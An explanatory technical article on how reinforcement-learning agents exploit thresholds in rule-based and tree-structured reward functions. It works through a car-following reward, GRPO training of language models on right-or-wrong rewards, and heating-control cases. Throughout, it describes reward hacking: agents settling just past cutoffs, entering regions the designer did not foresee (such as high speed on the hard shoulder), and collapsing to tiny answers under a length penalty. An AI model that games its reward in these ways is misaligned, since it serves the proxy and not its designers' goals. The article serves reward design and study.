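# How agents exploit cutoffs in rule-based and tree-structured reward functions

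## What a piecewise-constant reward is and why designers use one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score called the reward. Often a person writes the reward function, the formula that assigns a score to each situation. Some reward functions are smooth, so a slightly better situation gets a slightly higher score. Others are lists of if-then rules or decision trees. These give the same reward to every situation in a region, which is the set of situations that satisfy the same rules. The reward changes only at a region's edge, so the function is called piecewise constant. Each edge lies at a cutoff, or threshold, which is the value of a measured quantity at which a rule's result changes. The jump is the difference in reward between the two sides of the edge.

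Designers like cutoffs because people can read and check them. But a learning program optimises the rules exactly as written, and a cutoff is usually a rough proxy for something the designer cares about but left out of the rules.

### Agents, policies and returns

The agent is the learning program, and the environment is the world it acts in. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, describes their interaction as a cycle. The agent observes the state, a description of the current situation, and takes an action. It then observes the next state and receives a reward, which is a single number. For a self-driving car, the state might include its speed and the distance to the car ahead, and the actions might be how hard to brake or accelerate. The agent's policy is how it chooses an action in each state, and it learns by changing the policy to get more reward.

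What counts is the total over time. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the agent's task as choosing the policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards. Researchers call the sum the return, and they often discount it so that later rewards count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1. With γ = 0, the agent ignores everything after the next reward. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on every step forever has a discounted total of 10, and a reward of 0.2 on every step has a total of 2. Murphy leaves the choice of both γ and the reward to the designer, since both have to reflect the behaviour the designer wants.

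This cycle does not include the designer's goal. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2022) explicitly distinguish that goal from the reward. They describe a hidden "fitness" that measures how good a piece of behaviour truly is. The agent learns from the reward, which is a proxy for fitness. An agent can therefore earn a high reward while serving the goal badly, even when its learning works correctly.

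### Rule lists, trees and boxes

A rule list is a series of if-then statements checked in order. The first statement whose condition holds determines the output, and a final "else" covers all other cases. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) gives a four-line example that makes a yes-or-no prediction about a person from age, sex and number of prior offences. Replacing each prediction with a number turns the list into a reward function.

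Take a car that follows another on a motorway and collects a reward once a second:

```
if gap < 2 s               reward = -1
else if speed >= 25 m/s    reward =  1
else                       reward =  0.2
```

The gap is the time the rear car needs to reach the point where the car ahead is now. A French ministry explains its two-second rule in much the same way in a reply in the records of the Assemblée nationale. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), a two-second gap is 50 metres. The designer wants the car to keep enough room to avoid a collision and still make decent progress.

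A decision tree holds the same content as a set of branching tests. One starts at the top, follows the branch that matches each answer, and ends at a leaf, which holds the reward:

```
              gap >= 2 s ?
             /            \
           no              yes
           |                |
          -1        speed >= 25 m/s ?
                     /            \
                   no              yes
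                   |                |
                  0.2               1
```

Every test in this tree compares one feature with one number, as in Bewley and Lecue's reward trees. Such a test is called an axis-aligned split, meaning that on a chart with one axis per feature, it makes a straight cut at right angles to one axis. Repeated splits divide the chart into boxes, one for each leaf. The boxes are rectangles when there are two features and higher-dimensional equivalents when there are more.

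```
speed (m/s)
      |             |
      |             |     reward 1
      |             |
  25  |  reward -1  +------------------
      |             |
      |             |     reward 0.2
   0  +-------------+------------------  gap (s)
      0             2
```

Lecture notes from UMass give the general formula. If the regions are B₁, B₂ and so on, and region Bₘ carries the constant cₘ, then

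r(x) = Σₘ cₘ · I[x ∈ Bₘ]

where I equals 1 if situation x lies in the region and 0 if it does not. Exactly one term survives for any x, so the sum is just a way of looking up the right box. The jump, though, can vary along a single cutoff. Opening the gap past 2 seconds gains 2 points for a car at 30 m/s but only 1.2 for a car at 20 m/s. Passing 25 m/s gains 0.8 if the gap is long enough and nothing at all if it is not.

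Without discounting, the return of an episode is the sum of the time the agent spends in each box multiplied by that box's reward. Bewley and Lecue build their whole method on this property. A car that spends 10 seconds too close, 30 seconds in the fast box and 20 in the slow one earns −10 + 30 + 4 = 24. Where the car is within each box doesn't affect the return. A minute at a gap of exactly 2 seconds and a speed of 25 m/s earns 60 points, and so does a minute at 5 seconds and 35 m/s.

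Stanford's course notes *Tree-based methods* point out that boxes made by splitting one feature at a time cannot form every partition, and EPFL's *Decision trees* adds that a tree has to approximate a diagonal boundary with a staircase. The driving example avoids this only because its designer measured the gap in seconds. If the sensors reported metres instead, the two-second line would be the diagonal distance = 2 × speed, and the tree would need a separate minimum distance for each band of speeds. Between 25 and 30 m/s, the designer might require 60 metres, which is 2.4 seconds for the slowest car in the band, or 50 metres, which leaves the fastest car with less than 1.7 seconds. The choice of features therefore partly determines what the cutoffs can express.

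### Why designers choose this form

The most obvious reason to use a tree is that people can read it. EPFL's course page calls this the main attraction of a single tree, since it can be explained to someone who doesn't know what a model is. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (2023) places trees between linear formulas, which can express too little, and neural networks, which people cannot interpret. The paper deliberately uses only axis-aligned splits, because rules that combine several features are much harder to read when there are many features.

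A tree also lets anyone trace a reward to the rule behind it. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a simulated jet that has to keep close to another jet as it turns. The tree has 17 leaves. For one flight of 20 time steps, the paper lists which rules applied at each step, which fully explains the score. The reward climbed over the first 16 steps as the distance shrank, then collapsed when the jet dropped below an altitude of 50. Bewley and colleagues knew of no method that could extract such a short explanation from a neural network. However, the agents trained on trees performed somewhat worse. Across three flying tasks, they typically fell short of the ideal by 4% to 12% of the gap between ideal and random flying, compared with at most 1.4% for agents trained on neural-network rewards.

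Designers also use piecewise-constant rewards because many requirements already come as rules. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving cars, writes objectives such as avoiding pedestrians and staying on the correct side of the road as logical formulas and ranks them by priority. For collisions, it also includes a graded measure based on kinetic energy, so it doesn't rely only on a yes-or-no formula. In *AutoRule* (2025), a judging model checks a chatbot's answer against a written rule and may reply only yes or no. The judge must treat a rule that doesn't apply to the task as satisfied, so an answer that follows the rule and an answer to which the rule is irrelevant get the same score for that rule.

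French law has a rule similar to the car-following reward. *Article R412-12 du Code de la route* (2025), a copy of the legal text from OPPBTP, a safety body for the construction trades, first states the goal that the driver behind must keep enough distance to avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead brakes sharply or stops suddenly. It then sets a cutoff, the distance the vehicle covers in at least two seconds. A driver who breaks the rule automatically loses three licence points, whether the gap was 1.9 seconds or half a second. *Distances et vitesse*, a summary of the article by the state's road-information service, Bison Futé, keeps only the two seconds. Much of the appeal of a cutoff is that a police officer can enforce it and a programmer can code it, while "enough distance" needs a judgement every time.

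A designer who writes a reward tree by hand chooses each cutoff and can presumably explain it. Other trees come from an algorithm that infers the cutoffs from people's choices between pairs of behaviours, as in the work of Bewley and Lecue. A separate project, *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023), does this for tasks with visual input and uses the resulting trees to detect faulty rewards. Nobody chose the learned cutoffs, so a reader has to work out what they represent.

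### When a cutoff becomes an exploit

Reward hacking is when an agent finds an "effective but unintended way to obtain reward" (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). *AI Finds A Way*, the source of that phrase, loosely divides cases into those where the scoring rules reward the wrong thing and those where a bug or missing constraint in the environment lets the agent bypass the task. A cutoff exploit is behaviour that earns reward because of where a cutoff lies, or what a region includes, while failing the designer's goal. Most cutoff exploits belong to the first group.

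Plenty of behaviour at a cutoff is harmless. If the designer wants a car to obey a 130 km/h limit, the cutoff is itself the goal, so a car at 129 km/h has done everything the designer asked for. Driving slower would not make it more legal. EPFL's notes make a similar point about trees in general, that their steps are a weakness when the true relationship is smooth and a strength when it has thresholds.

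Whether a car that holds a steady 2.0-second gap is exploiting the two-second rule depends on the rule's purpose, which an observer cannot learn by watching the car. The car succeeds if the designer wants compliance with Article R412-12, but it may not if the designer wants to avoid collisions. Morin (2002), a member of the French parliament, raised this problem with the transport minister in *Question écrite n° 73515*, soon after the decree on following distances. At 130 km/h, a driver could avoid a fine by leaving 73 metres, just over two seconds, although several driving experts held that avoiding an accident took 170 metres, or about 4.7 seconds. The experts' figure looks strict, since a car ahead that brakes also needs some distance to stop, but even if avoiding a collision took only three seconds, a driver who kept to the legal minimum would be too close.

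Five behaviours appear when agents optimise rewards with cutoffs, and the car can illustrate each one. Its learning may stall at a gap of 0.8 seconds, because every small adjustment still earns −1 and trial and error doesn't reveal that a longer gap would help. Stalling is more a failure to learn than an exploit, though the same flat regions of the reward cause both. If the car does find the cutoff at 2.0 seconds, it may settle there or slightly above, because a longer gap earns no extra reward.

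The car may also stay in a second-best region, trailing a slow lorry at 0.2 points a second because overtaking would first mean a period at −1. A related behaviour, repeated crossing, appears when the agent is rewarded each time it enters a region. Murphy's example is a football-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. The car could exploit its reward in the same way if its designer added a bonus for each time the gap widened past 2 seconds.

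Finally, the agent may enter a region the designer did not foresee, or an unforeseen part of a familiar one. The region with reward 1 has no upper limit on speed, so it includes a car travelling at 60 m/s (216 km/h) with a two-second gap. It also includes the same car on the hard shoulder, since neither rule depends on the car's lane.

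## Why learning stalls inside a region

Most reinforcement learning algorithms make small changes to a policy and keep the ones that raise the return. No small change raises the return for the car stuck at a gap of 0.8 seconds, so the algorithm can discover that a longer gap earns a higher reward only if an attempt happens to land past the cutoff.

### How quickly the signal fades

Such attempts do happen, because an agent in training rarely does exactly what it aims to do. Many algorithms even add random noise to its actions so that it tries new behaviors.

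Suppose the agent aims at a value m and lands at m + s·z. Here z is a random draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and s is the width of the noise. The reward jumps by D at the cutoff c. The agent lands past the cutoff when z is at least (c − m)/s. Because the bell curve is symmetric, this has probability Φ((m − c)/s), where Φ(u) is the share of the curve below u. If the reward short of the cutoff counts as zero, then

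expected reward = D · Φ((m − c)/s)

To improve, the learner needs to know how this number changes when it shifts its aim. Differentiating with respect to m gives the slope:

slope = (D/s) · φ((m − c)/s), where φ(u) = e^(−u²/2) / √(2π)

φ(u) is the height of the bell curve at u. The noise has turned the step into a smooth ramp, but the ramp flattens very fast on either side of the cutoff:

| Distance from aim to cutoff | Slope | Attempts that cross |
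|---|---|---|
| 1 noise width | 0.242 · D/s | 1 in 6 |
| 3 noise widths | 0.0044 · D/s | 1 in 740 |
| 5 noise widths | 0.0000015 · D/s | 1 in 3.5 million |

For a car traveling at 25 m/s or more, the reward jumps by D = 2 points at the two-second cutoff. If the car aims for a gap of 0.8 seconds with a noise width of 0.4 seconds, it is three widths short of the cutoff, and the slope of its expected reward is 0.022 points per second of gap.

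For a fixed distance to the cutoff, more noise would help until its width equals that distance, where the slope is greatest. With a width of 1.2 seconds, the car's slope would be 0.40, about 18 times larger. But a quarter of its attempts would then produce a gap below zero, meaning a collision with the car ahead.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a related result for language models in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Their theorem concerns reward variance, which measures how far apart the rewards are for the outputs a model is likely to produce. As the variance falls, the time a model needs to improve by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Other things equal, a thousandfold drop in variance makes that minimum time ten times longer, even if the reward ranks every pair of outputs correctly. They also show that the same reward can have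 low variance for one model and higher variance for another. Similarly, in the car example, an erratic driver could learn from a reward that doesn't help a precise driver improve.

### Sampling, differentiating and planning

Algorithms that estimate the slope by sampling need only the reward of each attempt. They subtract the reward of a noiseless attempt from each attempt's reward, multiply the difference by that attempt's noise, divide by s², and average the results. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) show in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* that this estimate is correct on average even when the reward jumps.

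The slope estimate can still be very erratic. An attempt that lands at 2.1 seconds has noise of 1.3 and contributes 2 × 1.3 / 0.16, or about 16. Roughly one attempt in 740 crosses the cutoff and contributes a similar amount, while the others contribute zero, so the average is the slope of 0.022. If the car makes 100 attempts before each update, 87% of its batches contain no crossing.

Another approach uses a differentiable simulator, a physics program that calculates exactly how an outcome responds to a tiny change in the action. Its estimates are often much less noisy, but Suh and colleagues found that they fail completely at a step. The slope is zero everywhere except at the cutoff, which an attempt hits with probability zero, so the average slope is also zero. Because every sample gives the same value, the estimate looks perfectly reliable. Replacing the step with a steep ramp may not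 help, since the ramp is narrow and a small batch of attempts can easily miss it.

Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, confirmed the problem but doubt that it matters much in practice. They built a test that compares how much the rewards vary between attempts with how much the slopes vary. If the rewards vary a lot and the slopes hardly at all, the algorithm goes back to sampling. But on standard robotics tasks, careful control of the noise in the estimates worked well without the test. The jumps they discuss come mainly from contact and friction, so the finding is less reassuring for a reward that is flat almost everywhere. The test also doesn't help deep inside a region, because when no attempt crosses the cutoff, the rewards don't vary and both methods return zero.

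A planner simulates sequences of actions over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, and picks the sequence with the highest total reward. It doesn't need a slope, but at least one sequence it tries must reach the cutoff within the horizon. Say the car follows 20 metres behind another that holds 25 m/s, and the planner won't consider driving slower than 20 m/s. At 20 m/s, a two-second gap is 40 metres. The distance grows by 5 metres a second, so the car needs four seconds to reach that gap, ignoring braking time. A planner with a three-second horizon scores every plan at −3, so it can't rank them. With a five-second horizon, it finds the better plan at once, provided its search includes steady slow driving. A planner that improves its sequences by following slopes has the same trouble as the learners above.

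### When only effort varies

Designers often add small terms for fuel, effort or comfort to rule-based rewards. Inside a region, these terms are the only part of the reward that changes.

Continuous mountain car, a standard test problem, has this form. An underpowered car sits in a valley and must rock back and forth to build enough momentum to climb out. In *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (2019), the car receives +100 at the goal and loses the square of the force it applies on every earlier step. Until the agent first reaches the goal, the best policy it can find is to apply no force and stay at the bottom. Even with one form of added guidance, the agent reached the goal in only 40% of trials.

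The slope formula shows that even a small term of this kind can decide what the agent learns. Suppose the designer of the car-following reward adds a penalty of 0.03 points for each extra second of gap, to discourage dawdling. For a car that aims at a gap of 0.8 seconds with a noise width of 0.4, the cutoff contributes a slope of only 0.022 towards a longer gap. The penalty is larger, so the car learns to drive closer, even though lengthening the gap by 1.2 seconds would gain it 2 points at the cutoff. For a car that starts at 0.9 seconds, the slope from the cutoff is 0.045, which exceeds the penalty, so the car learns to drop back.

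### Groups of answers with the same score

Language models trained on problems with checkable answers often face the simplest possible step, a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and compares them. Each answer gets a number called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

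Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

Duncun, Ellison and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Mixed Groups*, give the probability of such a tie. If the model answers correctly with probability p, a group of G answers is all right or all wrong with probability

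p^G + (1 − p)^G

If a question has a 1% pass rate, the chance that all 16 samples in a group fail, and the group is wasted, is 0.99^16, or about 85%. Lowering that chance to 50% would take 69 samples. A question with a 99% pass rate wastes just as many groups, because a group is also wasted when every sample passes.

Ties are common in practice. In *PAPO* (2026), the share of answers with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% as a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a right-or-wrong reward, and accuracy levelled off over the same period. In *Selective Rollout* (2026), where an agent trained on multi-step tasks, tied groups averaged 42% of each round, ranging from 10% to 90%. The share drifted down because the attempts in early groups tended to all fail, while later groups more often mixed successes and failures.

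A tied group can still change the model if the training objective contains other terms, such as the penalty many developers add to keep the model from drifting from the original. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that this penalty dominates the update on tied questions.

Learning can stall when a model never succeeds at its task. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each and asked it to find the path from the centre to a given endpoint. The model's success rate was zero. Ordinary training failed, and so did three methods meant to help with rare rewards. Two of these methods score each reasoning step by whether continuing from it leads to success more often than before, so every step scores zero when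 no continuation succeeds. Prakash and Buvanesh then used a stronger model to judge the steps. This produced non-zero scores at least half the time, but the trained model still failed, often producing repeated characters.

Mixing in easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes, did work, without any change to the training algorithm. Other easy graphs taught the wrong skill: with only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and give up, and with paths only two nodes long, it learned to look up the answer without searching. An easy problem helps if it requires the same skill as the hard one, but a designer may not know in advance whether it does.

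### Filtering and reshaping tied groups

The best-known remedy comes from *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. It draws extra questions and discards those whose answers are all right or all wrong, until the batch is full. Adding this step, the last of several changes, raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50 points.

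Later results are less favourable to the filter. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that it improved the quantity the algorithm optimises but not accuracy on the task, and that it used more computation. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that the filter discards the hardest questions, because nearly all their groups contain only wrong answers, and so limits training to questions of medium difficulty. Its method adapts the number of samples to each question, so that hard questions can still produce a group with both right and wrong answers.

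Other methods try to predict which questions will produce mixed groups. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) draws a few trial answers per question and uses the rest of the sampling budget on questions with mixed results. It keeps hard questions with an occasional success because the model is probably about to learn them. Duncun and colleagues keep a running estimate of each question's pass rate and favour questions whose rates are close to those that recently produced mixed groups. On two models trained on mathematics, this raised average accuracy by 3.4 and 2.9 points over plain GRPO, with nearly 30% fewer samples than DAPO's filter needed. *QuasiMoTTo* (2026) instead spreads the answers within a group more widely, which produces fewer ties.

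Reshaping keeps the tied groups and gives them an artificial signal. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) adds made-up zero-reward answers to all-correct groups. With eight correct answers and one made-up failure, each correct answer gets an advantage of 1/3. Adding more failures raises this advantage, but according to the paper, a larger advantage doesn't lead to better performance. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) blends each group's results with a prior estimate of the pass rate, so the advantages in all-correct and all-wrong groups aren't exactly zero. This method scored better than plain GRPO.

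These tricks can reinforce or discourage a whole group of answers, but they can't distinguish which of eight equally scored answers was closest to being right. That requires a reward that measures finer differences. *TRCA* (2026) scores each step an agent takes, so attempts with the same final outcome can still receive different scores.

### Small terms at full strength

Adding extra reward terms is riskier under GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation and so magnifies tiny differences in those terms whenever the main reward is tied. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes this effect in image generation, where nearly identical scores lead to large updates.

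*The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (Yu, 2026) measured this damage on school mathematics problems. Each answer earned 1 if correct, minus up to 0.3 for length, so the shortest answer in an all-wrong group scored best. Over 40 training steps, accuracy fell from about 71.5% to 8%, and final answers shrank to 3 to 18 tokens. A filter that checked for ties in the total score did no better, at 4%, because the length penalty broke the ties in all-wrong groups. With a filter that checked only whether answers were correct, accuracy rose to 75.4%.

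Making the extra term smaller is the obvious fix, and Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, shows why it fails. Let s now stand for an answer's score on the extra term and λ for the weight the designer gives it. If the term accounts for nearly all the differences within a failed group, the advantage is

(λs − λ · mean of s) / (λ · standard deviation of s)

and λ cancels. Wang trained agents on simulated household tasks with a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. At weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, they all ended with a success rate of 1% or less. Agents in this state predicted their observations almost perfectly and accomplished nothing.

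Both authors avoided the collapse by subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. The choice of extra term also matters. In single runs, Yu saw no collapse when the term favoured longer answers or a particular format, perhaps because neither shortcut deletes the answer.

### Binary, graded and plain-error rewards compared

Fang, Zha and Di (2025), in *Do Math-Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?*, compared a step reward with smoother ones. Their models read New York transit alerts and predicted how many minutes each of 21,092 disruptions would last. The median disruption lasted 13 minutes. They trained four models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, for 100 steps and sampled eight answers per prompt.

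The main comparison used one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a tolerance of 30 minutes. The binary reward was 1 for any prediction less than 30 minutes off and 0 otherwise. The graded reward fell linearly from 1 for a perfect prediction to 0 at 30 minutes, and stayed at 0 beyond that. The third reward was minus the error in minutes. The table shows the share of predictions that came within each distance of the true duration, with the relative change from the graded reward in brackets.

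| Within | Graded | Binary | Plain error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 43.1% | 38.5% (−10.6%) | 41.9% (−2.9%) |
| 10 minutes | 63.7% | 54.8% (−14.0%) | 61.1% (−4.1%) |
| 30 minutes | 80.7% | 77.2% (−4.3%) | 79.9% (−1.0%) |
| 60 minutes | 87.6% | 87.2% (−0.4%) | 87.3% (−0.3%) |
| 120 minutes | 93.4% | 93.7% (+0.3%) | 93.3% (−0.1%) |

The losses at 5 and 10 minutes are expected in a flat region, since the binary reward gave the same reward for an error of 2 minutes as for one of 28. But the model trained on the graded reward also got within 30 minutes more often, so the binary reward was less effective even for the target it was designed to reward.

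These runs already used DAPO's filter for tied groups. With GRPO, which lacks it, the binary reward's losses were slightly larger, at 13.2% within 5 minutes and 14.8% within 10. Several runs with the binary reward also got worse towards the end of training.

However, the plain-error reward did worse than the graded one at every distance, although it has no flat regions. Even its average error in minutes was 2.3% higher. Fang and colleagues point out that durations vary enormously, so a few huge errors can make the updates unstable. The graded reward avoids this by giving all errors beyond its tolerance the same reward, but this creates a flat region there.

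The width of the tolerance also mattered. In a separate comparison, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on a more steeply graded reward got 47.1% of predictions within 5 minutes when the tolerance was 10 minutes. Widening the tolerance to 30 minutes cut that share by 11.3% but also lowered the average error by 2.9%.

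## Why agents stop just past a cutoff

Once an agent can reliably cross a cutoff, the reward gives it no reason to go further. Going further often takes more fuel, time or heat. When it does, the agent settles past the cutoff, rather than exactly on it, only because it might otherwise slip back across, and the distance it keeps is its safety margin.

### Deriving the safety margin

Take again the agent that aims at m, lands at m + s·z and earns D if it lands past the cutoff c. Now charge it k for each unit of progress. Its expected payoff is

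D · Φ((m − c)/s) − k · m

At the best aim, a little more progress gains exactly as much as it costs. The gain is the slope from the previous section, so

(D/s) · φ((m − c)/s) = k

Writing out the bell curve and solving for m − c gives

safety margin = s · √(2 ln(D / (k · s · √(2π))))

The equation has a second solution, the same distance short of the cutoff. An agent that starts beyond this point improves by moving towards the cutoff, but one that starts short of it improves by moving away from the cutoff.

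The table gives the formula's results for D = 10 and k = 1. The last column covers the case where the designer set the cutoff slightly too low, so that real trouble doesn't end until 0.2 units past it.

| Noise width s | Safety margin | Lands short of the cutoff | Lands short of the true limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 2% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.3% | 24% |
| 0.01 | 0.035 | 0.03% | almost always |

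More precise agents settle closer to the cutoff. They break the written rule less often but, if that rule is slightly wrong, they break the intended rule more often. Raising the reward D moves them only slightly farther from the cutoff, because D appears inside a logarithm and a square root. A hundredfold increase in D widens the most precise agent's margin from 0.035 to 0.046.

The car from the earlier sections shows the same effect. Its reward jumps by 2 points at a gap of two seconds, and it loses 0.03 points for each extra second. The best gap to aim for is 3.16 seconds for an erratic car with a noise width of 0.4 seconds, and 2.18 seconds for a precise car with a width of 0.05. If avoiding a collision takes a gap of three seconds, the erratic car is too close about a third of the time and the precise car is too close all the time. The erratic car moves closer if it starts at a gap below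 0.84 seconds and drops back if it starts above that, which is why it drove closer from 0.8 seconds and dropped back from 0.9.

The exact margin depends on the shape of the noise. If the noise is equally likely to take any value up to a maximum of w, the agent settles exactly w past the cutoff, provided the jump in reward is large enough to outweigh the cost. In the example with D = 10, the margin starts to shrink once the noise width passes about 2.4. Above about 4, the equation has no solution because further progress never adds enough expected reward to outweigh its cost. The formula also has no finite solution when there is no cost. In that case, the agent drifts inwards until the slope is too small to follow.

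### When crossing costs more than it pays

An agent that starts a distance d short of the cutoff loses k · d points by moving to it. Without noise, it should cross only if k · d is less than D. With D = 10 and k = 1, an agent 9 units away gains 1 point overall by crossing, while an agent 11 units away should stay where it is. Noise lowers this 10-unit limit because the agent also uses up points on a safety margin and still misses occasionally. The limit falls to 9.7 units at a noise width of 0.1 and to 8.8 at a width of 0.5.

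Stopping just past a cutoff looks just like the stalling in the previous section, but here the agent may have learned the reward function perfectly, in which case better exploration won't change its behavior.

Delay shortens the reach further. Suppose an agent loses 1 point at every step outside a region, and getting in takes n steps that each cost an extra p points of effort. If staying inside is free, the journey pays when

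γⁿ > p / (1 + p)

With p = 0.1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, the agent sets off if it can arrive within 238 steps. With γ = 0.9, the limit is 22 steps. A designer who changes γ to speed up training can therefore also change which agents set off.

A bonus for saving effort makes staying put even more attractive. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a controller for heating and cooling valves whose comfort penalty starts at a deviation of 0.5 °C from the target temperature and reaches its maximum at 2 °C. The designers could also have given the agent a bonus for using less energy than a set amount, but they set this bonus to zero because the agent would have earned it by keeping the valve closed while comfort collapsed. The cap on the comfort penalty would have made this problem worse, since letting a room drift more than 2 °C off target adds nothing to the penalty.

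### Small changes that flip the best policy

Suppose a noiseless agent starts 9.5 units short of the cutoff and loses 1 point for each unit it moves. If the reward for crossing is 9.6 points, the agent crosses and gains 0.1. If the reward is 9.4, it stays put and gains nothing. Reducing the reward by about 2% therefore lowers the agent's best net reward by only 0.1 points, but it stops the agent from crossing. Keeping the reward at 9.6 and moving the cutoff 0.2 units further away has the same effect.

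Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proved a general version of this. If no reward changes by more than δ, the best achievable return changes by at most δ/(1 − γ), but the best policy can change abruptly. The proof starts with a situation where two actions tie for best. It raises the second action's value by a tiny amount ε and works backwards to a reward function that produces the new values. That reward function differs from the original by at most ε(1 + γ), yet it makes the second action the only best one. An agent that had settled on the first action must then switch to remain optimal, however small ε is.

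The theorem's bound on the return is more useful for small changes in D than for small changes in c. Xu measures a change by the largest difference it makes to the reward in any situation. Moving a cutoff even slightly changes the reward by the whole jump for every situation between the old position and the new one, so the bound becomes too loose to be informative. Precise agents that keep using an old policy are most at risk. If the cutoff in the table moves 0.05 units further out, the agent with a noise width of 0.01 crosses on 6% of attempts instead of 99.97%, while the agent with a width of 0.5 still crosses on 97%.

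Xu points out that ties are common with right-or-wrong rewards because many courses of action earn the same score. The reward is also flat inside a region, so all positions there tie, and a very small extra term can break the tie. Without noise, the agent stops at the near edge of the region if there is a penalty of 0.001 per unit of progress, and goes to the far side if there is a bonus of 0.001 instead.

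Xu also proved that entropy regularization, a bonus for acting randomly, makes the policy change smoothly again. In the example above, a moderate bonus would make the agent cross 55% of the time when crossing gains 0.1 points and 45% of the time when it loses 0.1. This removes the sudden flip, but the agent now takes the worse option 45% of the time in both cases.

The experimental evidence is weaker than the proofs. Xu trained two copies of a 72-billion-parameter model using three reward models, and the only difference was a slight change to the safety reward model. The two copies scored differently on a range of safety and human-value tests. But Xu trained only one model per setting, so ordinary variation between training runs could explain the difference. The theory also assumes either a continuous reward or a finite number of situations and actions. Language models meet the second condition.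 A car whose gap can take any value meets neither, unless someone rounds its measurements to a grid.

### Jumps and kinks

Many rewards for staying within limits have a kink at each limit, where the slope changes but the reward doesn't jump. The penalty is zero inside a band and grows by L for each unit outside it. Economists make the same distinction for taxes, where they call a jump a notch.

Suppose an agent saves k for each unit it moves outwards. At a kink, without noise, it stops exactly at the cutoff as long as k is less than L, the penalty per unit beyond the cutoff. Once k exceeds L, each further unit saves more than the penalty it adds, so the agent keeps going until the savings shrink or it reaches a physical limit. At a jump, the first step outside incurs the full penalty D. The agent stays inside unless the total saving available outside exceeds D, but if it does leave, going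 further adds no penalty.

Noise brings out another difference. Moving the aim slightly outwards saves k on every attempt, but it costs L only on the attempts that land outside. The two balance when

share of attempts outside the band = k / L

The width of the noise doesn't appear in this formula. If the saving is a tenth of the penalty, an erratic agent and a precise one are both outside the limit a tenth of the time, though the precise one doesn't go as far past it. If the saving is half the penalty, both aim at the edge. So with a kink, how often an agent breaks the limit depends only on the ratio of the saving to the penalty, whereas a jump makes precise agents break it less often.

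### A jump in a car cabin

Heating and cooling are a natural test because designers usually specify a comfort band and holding a temperature takes energy. *Reinforcement Learning-based Thermal Comfort Control for Vehicle Cabins* (Brusey, Hintea and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that controlled the air vents in a simulated Jaguar saloon. Its reward jumped at the edges of the comfort band. The agent lost 1 point at every step when the passenger's equivalent temperature, which combines air temperature, radiant heat and airflow, was outside 24 ± 1 °C. It also lost 1/30,000 of a point at every step for each watt of power it used. Being outside the band therefore carried the same penalty as using 30 kilowatts, far more than the system normally drew.

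The trained agent kept the passenger comfortable 67% of the time, using an average of 0.77 kW. The next best controller, a simple on-off design, did so 55% of the time, using 0.88 kW. The agent presumably spent much of the remaining 33% of the time bringing the cabin into the comfort band, since the tests started from cabin temperatures between 0 and 50 °C. The average reward in the paper, −1.2, is about three times as negative as the reward formula would give for these figures, so comfort and power are safer to compare.

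In Brusey and colleagues' model, each degree of difference from the outside air leaks about 23 watts through the cabin's shell, which lowers the reward by less than 0.001 points per step. If the cabin temperature fluctuated by 0.2 °C around the agent's aim, then by the safety-margin formula the agent should have settled about 0.8 °C inside the band, close to the middle. If it fluctuated by only 0.02 °C, the margin should have been about 0.09 °C. They do not report the temperature at which the cabin settled, so we can't tell which of these happened, or whether the formula holds at all.

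The divisor on energy use does affect whether the agent tries to reach the comfort band. When Brusey and colleagues retrained the agent with divisors from 1,000 to about 32,000, comfort and energy use mostly rose together. At a divisor of 1,000, comfort is worth only as much reward as 1 kilowatt takes away, so a long spell of strong heating or cooling may lose the agent more reward than it ever gains from comfort. They also noted that from a very hot or cold start, an agent might need more than the 500 steps of an episode to reach the band, so that "any policy looks equally bad". They chose a discount factor of 0.99 partly because the agent is rewarded for reaching the band but not for getting closer to it.

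### Linear penalties in buildings

Controllers for buildings more often use a reward with a kink. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026), for example, penalises a data centre's temperature in proportion to how far it is outside the range of 20 to 26 °C.

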